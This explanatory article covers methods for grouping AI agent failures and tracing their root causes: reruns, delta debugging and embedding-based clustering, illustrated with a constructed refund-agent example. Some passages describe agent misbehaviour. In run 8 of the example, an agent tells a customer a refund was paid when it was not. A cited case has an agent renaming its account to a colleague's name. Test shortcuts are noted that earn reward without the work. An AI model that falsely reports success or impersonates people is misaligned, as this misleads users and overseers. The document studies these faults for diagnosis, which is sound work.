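# Grouping AI agent failures and tracing them to root causes

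## Failures, symptoms and root causes

Failure analysis of AI agents means finding out why an agent did not complete a task and which change would have made it succeed. An AI agent combines a large language model (LLM) with a program that lets the model act. The model proposes an action, such as a web search, an edit to a file or a payment. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the *harness*; other researchers call it a scaffold.

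A run's *trajectory* is the ordered record of its messages, actions and resulting observations. Each numbered entry is a *step*, produced by one agent even when several share the task. In a refund, one step might look up the order and the shop's policy, another might call the payment tool, and a third might write to the customer. The run fails if its result does not meet the task's requirements. Usually a short program called a *checker* determines this by inspecting the files or database entries left at the end. Where no program can check the result, testers ask another LLM, called the *judge*, to evaluate it.

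### Why a search returns look-alikes

Collecting failures is slow when a tester writes the tasks by hand. An *automated failure search* generates tasks, runs the agent on them, keeps the runs that fail and uses them to choose what to try next. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) built one in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* and tested several systems with it, including an assistant that finds restaurants and other venues for drivers. Their program describes each test as a list of features, such as venue type, minimum rating, politeness and dropped words. An LLM turns the list into a request, for example "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." After scoring the answers, the program takes the tests that produced the worst ones, swaps and alters some of their features, and runs the resulting tests as the next batch. In two hours on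 the open-source version of the assistant, the search found two to four times as many failures as random testing.

Guided search produces tests that resemble the ones they were derived from, and their failures are similar too. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all their methods, clustered them by text similarity, and sampled the same number from each method. Failures from guided search covered 75% of the clusters, and those from random testing covered 82%. A version of guided search that also rewarded distance from earlier failures covered 86% but found fewer failures in total. On the industrial version of the same assistant, guided and random testing both covered 94%, so how much a search concentrates on similar failures depends on the system under test. Clusters of similar text are only a rough proxy for root causes.

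When Huang and colleagues' system finds a new kind of failure, it schedules three *sibling tasks* that keep the suspected condition but change the domain, the data or the output format. For example, a spreadsheet analysis might become a database query, with both tasks requiring a saved file. If the agent fails again, the result supports the suspicion and increases the number of failures, but not the number of known weaknesses. Their 1,244 failures therefore include many deliberate near-repeats.

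### Symptom, trigger, location and root cause

The *symptom* is what is wrong at the end of a failed run, such as a missing file. The *location* is the step or component where the run went wrong. The *trigger* is the condition in the task or environment under which the error arises. The *root cause* is the weakness whose correction would stop the failure.

Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that computes a total and stops without saving the report that the task required. The symptom is the missing file, and the location is the point after the computation where the agent should have saved it. The trigger is a task that asks for a file, and the correction is to write it. If the agent had tried to save the file and the write operation had failed, the symptom would be the same, but an instruction to save the result would not help.

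A symptom can appear long after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against endless waiting would treat the symptom and end the run sooner, but still without the repository. The run went wrong when the agent renamed the account instead of searching the directory.

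Wang and colleagues also measured how closely symptoms correspond to origins. An LLM read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full. For each run, it recorded the phase of work in which the error entered and the kind of state affected, and it assigned symptom labels from MAST, a published list of failure categories. Each of the ten frequent labels covered between 4 and 11 different points of entry. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabricated fact, 6 with a corrupted handoff between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. The same origin can also appear as different symptoms, since a wrong decision while planning the task was among the three most common points of entry for all ten labels.

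The researchers report no human agreement figures for these annotations and expect that a human check would change some of the origin labels, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, an engineer could not tell from the label "incorrect verification" what to repair unless a recheck merged most of the five kinds of origin into one. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call tools, provides some evidence from actual repairs. Correcting a run at the stage its analysis identified as the source recovered 72.4% of failed instances. The paper adds that the visible failure label can lead to the wrong correction when the source is further upstream.

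### Four criteria for calling two failures the same

The number of weaknesses a set of failures represents depends on when two failures count as the same. Four criteria are used in practice: same symptom, same step or component, same trigger, and same fix.

Sorting failures by symptom takes almost no effort, because a script can group them by the errors the checker has already recorded. This helps measure harm, such as how often customers receive the wrong amount, but for the reasons above it is a poor guide to repair.

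Sorting failures by step or component tells a team which part of the system to inspect and who should do it. A person or a judge first has to read the trajectory and identify the step that mattered, often the *decisive step*, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Failures at the same location can still come from different defects. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, uses a judge to remove duplicates from a list of known bugs. The judge's instructions treat matching code locations as weak evidence of duplication because one function can contain two separate defects.

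Anyone who wants to predict when a failure will return, or to write a test that provokes it, needs to know its trigger. Reading a trajectory gives only a guess at the trigger. Confirming the guess takes further runs that change the suspected condition and as little else as possible. The workbench in *AgentCheck* (2026) does this for tools by replaying the agent with one tool response corrupted and all the others held constant, then comparing the result with the clean run. The drawback of using the trigger as the criterion is that one condition can expose two different weaknesses in the same agent.

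Grouping failures by whether the same fix resolves them comes closest to grouping them by root cause, and it is the right criterion for counting weaknesses. It also takes the most work, because it requires making a correction and then rerunning every failure that the correction is supposed to cover. Even for ordinary program crashes, *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) calls manual analysis impractical to do for every finding, and instead uses a crash signature made of the fault type and up to three function names.

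A second difficulty with fixes is how broad a fix may be. A much better model might repair every failure in a set, but that would not mean the failures had one cause. *PROBE* requires that a single fix resolve both bugs *because* they are the same defect. This excludes such broad fixes, but somebody still has to judge whether the defect is the same. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) has the same problem when it matches reported bugs against known ones. One report may cover several known bugs, several reports may together describe one, and two descriptions may refer to different points in one causal chain. Its criterion accepts a match in either direction. That is sensible for deciding whether a tester found a known bug, but a count requires somebody to choose a fixed level of detail.

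### A constructed example: eight failed refunds

In this invented example, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It looks up the order and the refund policy, calls a payment tool, and writes a closing message to the customer. Eight of its runs fail.

| Run | What happened | Symptom | Step | Trigger | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent paid half the price under last year's rules | Wrong amount | Lookup | Outdated policy page | Check the policy date |
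| 2 | Agent deducted a fee that the shop has abolished | Wrong amount | Lookup | Outdated policy page | Check the policy date |
| 3 | Order had seven items; agent refunded the five it saw | Wrong amount | Lookup | Result list cut at five entries | Read every result page |
| 4 | Order was sixth in the list; agent reported no such order | No refund | Lookup | Result list cut at five entries | Read every result page |
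| 5 | Order was ninth in the list; agent closed the case | No refund | Lookup | Result list cut at five entries | Read every result page |
| 6 | Payment call timed out; agent apologised and stopped | No refund | Payment | Payment tool timeout | Retry after a timeout |
| 7 | Payment call timed out; agent referred the customer to a phone line | No refund | Payment | Payment tool timeout | Retry after a timeout |
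| 8 | Payment call timed out, as did the retry; agent reported the refund as paid | No refund | Closing message | Payment tool timeout | Confirm payment before reporting success |

Grouping the runs by symptom gives 2 groups, by trigger 3 and by fix 4. Grouping by symptom wrongly separates runs 3 and 4, which one correction would fix, and combines runs 4 and 6, which share only a customer left without money. Grouping by the step where the run went wrong also gives 3 groups, but they differ from the trigger groups. Runs 1 to 5 all went wrong at the lookup, and run 8 is in a group of its own.

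Grouping by trigger puts run 8 with runs 6 and 7. A team that stopped there would add a retry rule and consider the timeouts solved. But the agent in run 8 had already retried, so the rule would not have prevented it from messaging a customer about a payment that never happened. If a rule had required the agent to confirm the payment, it would have found that nothing had gone out and returned to the payment step. That rule would not help with runs 6 and 7, in which the agent never claimed success.

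These triggers have real counterparts. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists tools that return stale data as though it were current, and tools that report success without changing anything. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a timeout can reach the agent after the server has already completed the action. A plain retry of a refund could then pay the customer twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if there is proof that the action never took place or if the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request. Whether an agent reuses the valid key can depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second, superfluous key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate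 recovery key". Two sibling models reused the valid key every time, and the experiment covered just four synthetic tasks.

A careful engineer would therefore reword the timeout fix so that, after a timeout, the agent looks up the payment, pays again only if none exists, and reports what the lookup returned. That one rule repairs runs 6, 7 and 8, and the count by fix drops from four to three. Four is correct for the fixes as worded in the table, but any count of weaknesses depends on a similar choice of wording, which usually goes unstated.

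### Why agents are harder than ordinary software

When an ordinary program crashes, it leaves a *stack trace*, the list of functions that were active at that moment. Programmers group crashes whose traces look alike. This method is imperfect. *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching* (2023) notes that the same cause can leave different traces, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives a case in which grouping by trace would have overstated the number of bugs a hundredfold. Stack traces still give programmers a starting point, but agent failures rarely produce them. In runs 1 to 5 of the refund example, every tool returned a normal response and nothing crashed. Across five agent configurations, *AgentCheck* identified silent faults in the data, rather than crashes, as the dominant weakness.

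Diagnosing an agent's failure relies on its trajectory, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes as the agent's counterpart to an execution trace. A trajectory is longer and vaguer than an execution trace, and the step containing the error looks like the steps around it. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure when the error occurred, the median was 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the error, and in one case 126 steps after.

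Chance also makes failures harder to trace. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not make the outcomes repeatable. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different solution strategies. A single failed trajectory therefore cannot show whether the agent has a weakness that causes failure every time or only rarely.

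A failed run can also contain more than one error. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. Correcting only one of the faults might leave such a run failing, so a correct fix can look wrong when tested. Such a run also belongs in two groups, and a procedure that puts each run in exactly one group cannot record that.

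Finally, the weakness may lie outside the model, in the prompt, a tool, the harness or the test. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 28.0% to mismatched data formats and 21.9% to changes in software the projects depend on. The sample comes from the projects' issues and code changes, so it probably understates model weaknesses, which maintainers cannot patch. Wang and colleagues found other examples in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which human annotators named the responsible agent. In 26 of its 58 hand-crafted runs, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25 runs, the annotators blamed a different agent from the one the filter had stopped.

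*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judge to treat a broken environment, a wrong grader or a dropped instruction as the cause even if the agent responded badly to it. The tests themselves also need checking. Over 1,451 rounds of building test tasks, Huang and colleagues' reviewing agent found 323 in which the checker did not evaluate the requested outcome and 255 in which it enforced a requirement that the task never stated. They rejected those tasks before testing any agent on them. Without that review, a search would have recorded some of the resulting failures as weaknesses of the agent.

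Someone with many failed runs first discards the failures that do not repeat, shortens the remaining runs, and then groups and classifies them. Next, they look for the responsible agent and step, first in the log and then by replaying the run. It is worth testing whether a group has one cause and estimating how many distinct weaknesses there are only after that.

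## Discarding chance failures and shrinking the rest

A pile of failed runs needs cleaning before anyone groups it. Failures that come from a lost connection or a faulty test would form groups that match no weakness in the agent. Irrelevant details can also make two failures with the same trigger look different. The clean-up has four steps:

1. Remove the runs that ended because of the infrastructure, for example after an API error or a truncated model output.
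2. Check the tests behind the remaining failures, and remove the failures that come from faulty ones.
3. Run the agent again on each remaining task and keep the failures that repeat.
4. Strip each repeating failure down to the conditions it needs.

The tests need checking before the reruns, because a test that no agent can pass fails every time, and a rule that keeps repeated failures will keep those too. If 6 of 124 failures came from such tests and the reruns then removed half of the 124, the share of false failures would rise from 5% to 10%.

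### Faulty tests

Huang and colleagues first used a program to check that each candidate test passed with a reference solution and failed with no action. The reviewing agent then compared the instruction with the checker's code. Over the 1,451 rounds of building, the program rejected 349 candidates and the agent rejected another 638, or 58% of those that remained. A candidate could go through up to five rounds, so the 987 rejections cover fewer than 987 different tests.

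Some of the defects lower the failure count and others raise it. In 565 rounds the reviewer found a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work, which hides failures. In 220 rounds the instruction left out a rule that the agent needed, and in 92 nobody could have followed the instruction as written. These last two defects cause failures that aren't evidence of a problem with the agent.

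Some faults got through both checks. Huang and colleagues sorted 940 failures from the tests they had accepted, and classed 95.0% as substantive, 3.1% as harness problems and 1.9% as formatting problems. A team would subtract the last two groups, about 47 failures, before counting weaknesses. The true number may be higher, because a manual inspection of 20 randomly chosen test environments found 6 with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. In one kind of ambiguity, the checker required exact spacing that the instruction never specified. With a sample of 20, the real share of flawed environments could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Format problems may explain so few of the failures because an ambiguous format does no harm when the agent happens to choose the accepted version.

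One flawed test can also appear several times among the failures. The 1,244 failures that Huang and colleagues studied came from 347 environments, an average of 3.6 each, because each environment had several runs and some runs contained more than one error.

A test that every agent fails is worth checking, but it may be sound. Huang and colleagues audited nine environments in which every agent had failed, and the reference solution passed in all nine. In *PreAct* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones and desktop computers, both underlying models failed four tasks with all five random seeds and under every setting. *PreAct* attributes these failures to the interface, including an image canvas missing from the accessibility tree, the structured description of what is on the screen. Repeated failure alone therefore cannot show whether the agent is weak or the interface is defective.

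### What remained after reruns in one study

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) needed failures that repeat reliably because their benchmark scores other models on correcting them. They ran small models as agents in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where a program compared the final refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails with the expected ones.

| Stage | Runs left | Removed at this stage |
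|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 792 | |
| Clean failures | 124 | 632 successes, 31 runs that used up their step budget, 3 infrastructure errors, 2 runs by a model that the researchers dropped |
| Failed at least two of three attempts | 78 | 46 |
| Still failed under replay | 62 | 16 |

Canale and Soulis set aside the 31 runs that used up their budget because no single correction can fix inefficiency. That suits their benchmark, but someone counting weaknesses should group those runs separately. In 26 of them, the agent completed the task but failed to end the run, which is also a weakness.

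### Why "two of three" is a lenient rule

Canale and Soulis's rule was to keep a failure if the agent "fails at least two of three independent fresh attempts". An agent that fails a task 20% of the time would do that in only 10% of cases. However, they reran only the 124 runs that had already failed, twice each, and counted the original failure as one of the three. Each of these failures therefore needed just one more failure in two tries to be kept. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)², which is 36% when p is 20% and 84% when p is 60%.

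| True failure rate | At least 2 failures in 3 new runs | At least 1 failure in 2 reruns | 2 failures in 2 reruns | At least 4 failures in 5 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 36% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 35% | 64% | 16% | 9% |
| 60% | 65% | 84% | 36% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.8% | 90% | 98% |

The number of chance failures left after reruns depends on how many tasks the agent usually completes. Suppose it fails 20% of the time on 800 tasks and 60% of the time on another 200. One run of each task gives about 160 failures from the easier tasks and 120 from the harder ones. Rerunning each failed task twice and keeping only those that fail at least once more leaves about 58 and 101. More than a third of the remaining failures come from tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time.

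A better rule ignores the original failed run and counts only the reruns. Keeping tasks that fail at least four of ten reruns retains 95% of those with a true failure rate of 60% and 12% of those with a true rate of 20%. For 124 failures, this takes 1,240 extra runs instead of 248.

### Calibration by replay

Canale and Soulis added a second filter, which they call calibration. For each of the 78 failures, they restored the state just before the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. They then repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue from there. This is a *placebo replay*, which corrects nothing and measures how often the agent recovers unaided. They ran five of these replays per failure and kept the failure if the agent succeeded at most once, a spontaneous success rate of at most 20%. The original failure does not count as one of the five. The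 last column of the table above shows how much stricter this is than the rerun rule.

The 62 failures that remained had a mean spontaneous success rate of 3.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because it comes from the same five replays that decided which failures to keep. It also depends on where the replay starts. By the first irreversible action, the agent has usually done much of its reading, so if it overlooked the current policy, every replay starts with that omission. When Canale and Soulis replayed the same 62 runs from randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Passing calibration means that a particular run was unlikely to succeed from a particular point, but the agent may still do better on a fresh attempt.

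The rerun rule can still let unreliable failures through. In a pilot, Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent that passes 92% of these tasks, made 210 first attempts, and only 3 of its failures met the two-of-three rule. Under replay, it succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none of the three was a reliable failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker agent, had produced 21 calibrated failures on 20 of the same tasks. At least one task must have produced more than one of them, so even calibrated failures include near-repeats.

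### What reruns cannot settle

A failure that does not repeat can still come from a real weakness. An agent that issues a duplicate refund in one run out of ten has a defect worth fixing, yet the two-of-three rule would discard that failure 81% of the time. It is safer to record a failure rate for every task and keep the discarded runs on file. The final count then covers weaknesses that cause failure above some threshold, such as half the time, and readers should know what that threshold is.

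Failing twice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a rerun rarely follows the same trajectory. Besides randomness in the model's output, *Chronicle* (2026) gives two reasons: tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. For example, an agent may fail the same refund task by paying the wrong amount in one run and paying nobody in another. The second failure should count as a repeat only if at least the symptom matches.

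### Delta debugging, step by step

A failure that recurs in the reruns still includes every detail of its original task, and most of those details are irrelevant. *Delta debugging* removes them automatically. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) recommends running it every time a test fails. Zeller's preprint of that work, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a crash of the Mozilla browser that followed 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. After 139 automated runs, 3 actions and 1 line were left. The short version also helps with counting failures, because it covers other reports that differ only in irrelevant details.

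The method needs a situation that works, a situation that fails, and a list of the changes between them. In this constructed example, the refund agent handles a simple request correctly. It fails in an environment with eight changes:

1. The order page shows the status "refund requested".
2. Another customer has the same name.
3. The order list runs to two pages.
4. An outdated policy page sits beside the current one.
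5. The customer's message contains a false claim.
6. The order already has a partial refund.
7. The first payment call times out.
8. The second payment call times out.

The agent tells the customer the money has been sent when it has not. This failure requires changes 1, 7 and 8 together, which the tester does not know. After two timeouts, the agent mistakes the status on the order page for proof of payment.

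The procedure splits the changes into two halves and tests each one. If a half reproduces the failure, the search continues with that half. If neither does, the procedure splits the changes into smaller parts, tests each part by itself, and then tests the remaining changes with each part left out in turn. If the failure still occurs without a part, the procedure discards that part. The search ends when every part is a single change and each one is necessary to reproduce the failure.

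| Round | Changes present in each test | Failure appears? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4; 5–8 | No; no | Split into pairs |
| 2 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | No in all four | Leave out one pair at a time |
| 3 | 3–8; 1–2 with 5–8 | No; yes | Drop 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Drop 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 1; 2; 7; 8 | No in all four | Leave out one change at a time |
| 6 | 2, 7, 8; 1, 7, 8 | No; yes | Drop 2 |
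| 7 | 1, 8; 1, 7 | No; no | Stop with 1, 7 and 8 |

This takes 17 tests, while trying every combination would take 254. Zeller counts 19 for the same pattern because two combinations come up twice. For n changes, the worst case is n² + 3n tests, or 88 here. If a single change is responsible and every combination that includes it fails, 2 log₂ n tests are enough, or 6 here.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one change makes the failure disappear. It is guaranteed to contain no smaller failing combination only if the test is monotone, so that adding changes to a failing combination never cures it. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions that route an agent to its skills, names this as a condition of the method. Agents can violate this condition. For example, adding an outdated policy page might prompt the agent to look everything up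 again, including the payment, and so prevent the error.

### Shrinking towards a different failure

The test in the example checks whether the agent falsely reports a payment. A test that checked only whether the run failed could go wrong in the first round. Changes 1–4 include the outdated policy page, and if that page led the agent to pay the wrong amount, the search would continue with that half, discard both timeouts, and end up describing a different weakness.

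Zeller measured this effect on ordinary programs. A 10,000-character input to a text formatter shrank to 3 characters when any crash counted as the failure, but only to 393 when the crash had to have the original stack trace. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system that translates COBOL programs with an LLM, delays the shrinking for the same reason. It attempts repairs with the full input first and uses delta debugging only in the final round. For agents, the equivalent precaution is to compare symptoms and treat a run that fails in a different way as inconclusive. Zeller's procedure already has an "unresolved" outcome for such cases.

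### When each test can come out either way

Delta debugging assumes that a given combination of changes always has the same outcome. Suppose the agent makes its false report in 60% of runs when changes 1, 7 and 8 are all present, and in 5% of runs otherwise. With one run per test, the 17 results match the table only 11% of the time (0.6³ × 0.95¹⁴). If the agent happens to succeed when it would usually fail, the search keeps changes that do not matter. If it happens to fail when necessary changes are missing, the search discards those changes permanently.

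Repeating each test makes the search more reliable but takes more runs. With five runs per combination and a threshold of two failures, the whole search matches the table 55% of the time and takes 85 runs. With ten runs and a threshold of four, it matches 83% of the time and takes 170 runs. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes ProbDD, a later variant that uses probabilities to estimate which elements will remain in the final result. These probabilities do not correct for a test whose outcome varies.

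Repeating a test takes the least compute when the test is a single model reply. *DDOR* (2026) uses delta debugging to shorten harmless prompts that a model refuses, and reduces a question about a misleading email for a security training exercise to the words "create misleading". For longer tasks, it is better to save compute by running fewer tests, removing related parts together. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) does this with the code changes that an agent leaves behind after a successful repair. It groups the edits made between two test runs, and tests removing whole groups before single edits. This removed about 18% to 33% of the unnecessary changes, with roughly half as many checks as delta debugging. In one Linux repair, only 3 of the agent's 21 changed lines were necessary.

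Their checks run the finished code, whereas shrinking a failure means rerunning the agent for each check. The grouping should still carry over. In the refund example, a tester could start by removing the policy page and the false claim together, and treat the two timeouts as one unit.

Even so, few teams could shrink every failure. At 170 runs each, shrinking the 62 failures that Canale and Soulis kept would take 10,540 runs, more than the 6,258 replays in their entire study. With thousands of failures, it makes more sense to shrink the most harmful ones first, then one or two from each group after grouping.

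## Grouping thousands of failures by similarity

A tester can read and sort by hand the thirty failures left after a clean-up, but if thousands are left, software has to make most of the comparisons. The number of groups then depends on which text represents each failure, how the software measures similarity, which pairs a judge reads, and how matching pairs are combined into groups.

Researchers do not always disclose these choices. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for cases where an agent misuses correct information from its memory. In 8,000 test runs on one memory system, the search found an average of 45.3 "unique" failures, compared with 12.7 for random testing. The paper never defines "unique", so these could be about 45 different weaknesses or a few weaknesses that appear in many wordings.

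### Exact signatures

The method that takes the least computation treats two failures as the same if their recorded errors match exactly. Its accuracy is easiest to measure on program crashes, because testers often know which bug caused each one.

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of grouping crashes, using about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. Crashwalk groups crashes only if their stack traces are identical. Igor and DeFault compare records of the code that ran. The paper's own method, also called GPTrace, turns each crash's stack trace and memory-error report into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then groups crashes whose embeddings are close.

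The table shows the total number of groups across all 14 programs and the average purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so it falls when a method puts different bugs in the same group. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the group that holds the most crashes from their bug, so it falls when a method splits one bug across several groups.

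| Method | Groups for 50 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% |

Crashwalk rarely mixed bugs but often split them. For xmllint, a program with 8 known bugs, Crashwalk made 825 groups and GPTrace made 22.

Igor's total of 40 groups is closer to the true number of bugs than GPTrace's 75, but its groups are much worse. It split one program's only bug into two groups and merged another program's seven bugs into two. These opposite errors partly cancelled out in the total, so a plausible number of groups is not evidence that the groups are right.

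Exact matching works for agent failures only when a tool returned an error message. A signature made of the last tool call and its arguments would put every failed refund in its own group, because each call contains a different order number. A signature without the arguments would put all failed refunds in one group. Matching on short labels written by a model can also split up failures that belong together. Huang and colleagues found that "inconsistent-timing-artifact" and "invalid-timing-artifact" can describe the same failure.

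Hand-written rules are a little more flexible. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) applies twelve of them to failed runs. One marks runs that end in fewer than three steps, and another marks repeated searches with nearly the same words. The system also has an LLM describe each failure, merges descriptions that share at least half of their combined words, and drops groups with fewer than three entries. Counting shared words misses paraphrases, since "stopped without saving the report" and "never wrote the output file" share only the word "the". Dropping small groups removes noise, but also any weakness the tests triggered only once or twice.

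### Explanations instead of whole trajectories

A whole trajectory contains every clue, but most of it concerns the task rather than the error. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report by the security company Rival on its own analysis system, covers 10,515 runs in which four models judged whether a code scanner's warnings were real vulnerabilities. Dar represented each run by how often each kind of behaviour occurred. Runs by different models on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs by the same model on different warnings. Grouping whole runs by similarity would therefore mostly sort them by task.

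Many procedures have an LLM read each failed run and write a short account of what went wrong. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, the LLM describes the earliest step where the agent made a clear mistake, and people then help sort the descriptions. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of coordination between agents, uses a neutral prompt that lists no failure types, so that the model doesn't simply pick one.

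Huang and colleagues ask for more structure. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the task, the checker's feedback and the trajectory, then writes a summary and an explanation. The explanation covers what the agent did or failed to do, the stage of the task, the trigger and the correction. Their program joins these parts into one text. For run 4 of the refund example, it might read:

> The agent told the customer that the order did not exist because it read only the first page of results. It should have opened the remaining pages. A result list cut at five entries triggered the failure during order lookup.

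The text for run 5 would be almost the same, because the agent also missed an order beyond the fifth entry. The text for run 6, where a payment timed out, would differ in trigger, stage and correction. A run with two errors gets two explanations, so it can appear in two groups.

This approach puts a failure in the wrong group when the explanation for it is wrong. Huang and colleagues test some explanations on sibling tasks, but they group failures using only the text of the explanations, not the test results.

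### Measuring similarity

Software usually measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Explanations of agent failures all resemble one another, because they all describe an agent making a mistake. Huang and colleagues checked this on 12 failures that they had sorted by hand into three kinds. Pairs of the same kind had an average similarity of 0.704, and pairs of different kinds 0.656, which is too close to separate them reliably. They therefore subtract the average embedding of all the failures from each one:

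$$\psi(r) = \frac{\phi(r) - \bar{\phi}}{\lVert \phi(r) - \bar{\phi} \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{sim}(r, r') = \psi(r) \cdot \psi(r')$$

Here φ(r) is the embedding of failure r, φ̄ is the average embedding, and dividing by the length scales each result to length 1. For example, the two-number embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 because both start with a large 10. Their average is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

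On the 12 failures, the subtraction widened the similarity gap between same-kind and different-kind pairs from 0.048 to 0.162. It also makes the similarity of two failures depend on the other failures in the set. The threshold for an automatic match was 0.630 with 664 failures and 0.568 with 1,244, so a tester has to choose it again as the set grows.

### Which pairs a judge reads

Embeddings can place two failures close together because they involve the same kind of file or tool. A judge can compare the explanations, triggers and corrections and decide whether the errors are the same, but there are many pairs to compare. The 1,244 failures make 1,244 × 1,243 / 2 = 773,146 pairs. At an assumed 500 tokens per pair, judging them all would take 387 million tokens, more than the 365 million input tokens that 936 of the agents' runs used. With 10,000 failures, there would be almost 50 million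 pairs.

Huang and colleagues reduce the number as follows:

1. The judge labels a sample of pairs that covers the whole range of similarity.
2. The program sets an upper threshold, the lowest similarity above which the judge called at least 90% of the sample pairs the same. It accepts all pairs above this threshold without further reading.
3. It sets a lower threshold, the highest similarity below which the judge called at least 98% of the sample pairs different. It rejects all pairs below this threshold.
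4. Between the thresholds, the judge reads only pairs in which one failure is among the 15 most similar to the other. The remaining pairs count as different.

For the 1,244 failures, this left 8,655 pairs, or 1.1% of all possible pairs. Stored answers from earlier runs covered 7,150 of them, so the judge had to read only 1,505. In a trial with 182 failures, the limit of 15 neighbours reduced the judge's reading by 75.5% and preserved all 53 groups.

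A judge cannot recover a match that never reaches it. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) describes this limit for crash reports. GPT-4o improved the results by reordering the candidates from an embedding search, but it could not choose the right report if the search had missed it. The risk is similar for agent failures. If 700,000 pairs fell below the lower threshold and 0.5% of them were true matches, the program would reject 3,500 matches before the judge read them. Some of those pairs would still end up in the same group because both failures resemble a third.

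In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model reads one failure at a time instead of comparing pairs. It compares the failure's cause with the descriptions of the existing groups, then assigns the failure to one of them or opens a new group. It can also rename a group whose description would mislead later assignments. Grouping 1,244 failures takes 1,244 readings, although each prompt gets longer as the number of groups grows. The result can also depend on the order of the failures, because early ones shape the descriptions used to group later ones.

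### How chains of links merge groups

Accepted pairs form a network in which failures are points and accepted pairs are the links between them. The simplest rule puts two failures in one group if any path of links connects them, so a single wrong link can merge two groups. Suppose two weaknesses have 50 failures each, which makes 2,500 pairs between them. If a judge read all of these pairs and had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, there would be a 92% chance of at least one wrong link.

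Chains can also form when every link looks reasonable. In this constructed example, the refund agent fails in four ways:

- A: It reads one page of results and reports that the order does not exist.
- B: It reads one page of results and refunds only the items on that page.
- C: It reads every item but leaves one out of the total.
- D: It adds up the items correctly but deducts an abolished fee.

Failures A and B have a similarity of 0.66, B and C 0.61, and C and D 0.60. With a threshold of 0.57, all four form one group, even though A and C have a similarity of only 0.20, B and D 0.15, and A and D −0.10.

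Huang and colleagues prevent this with a test of the whole group, which they call a density constraint. A group K with more than one failure must satisfy

$$d_{\text{in}}(K) - d_{\text{out}}(K) \ge \mu$$

where d_in is the average similarity over all pairs in the group, whether linked or not, and d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it. The margin μ was 0.02 in their main analysis. If a group fails the test, the program removes its weakest links one by one until the group breaks apart, and then tests each part. A single failure passes automatically.

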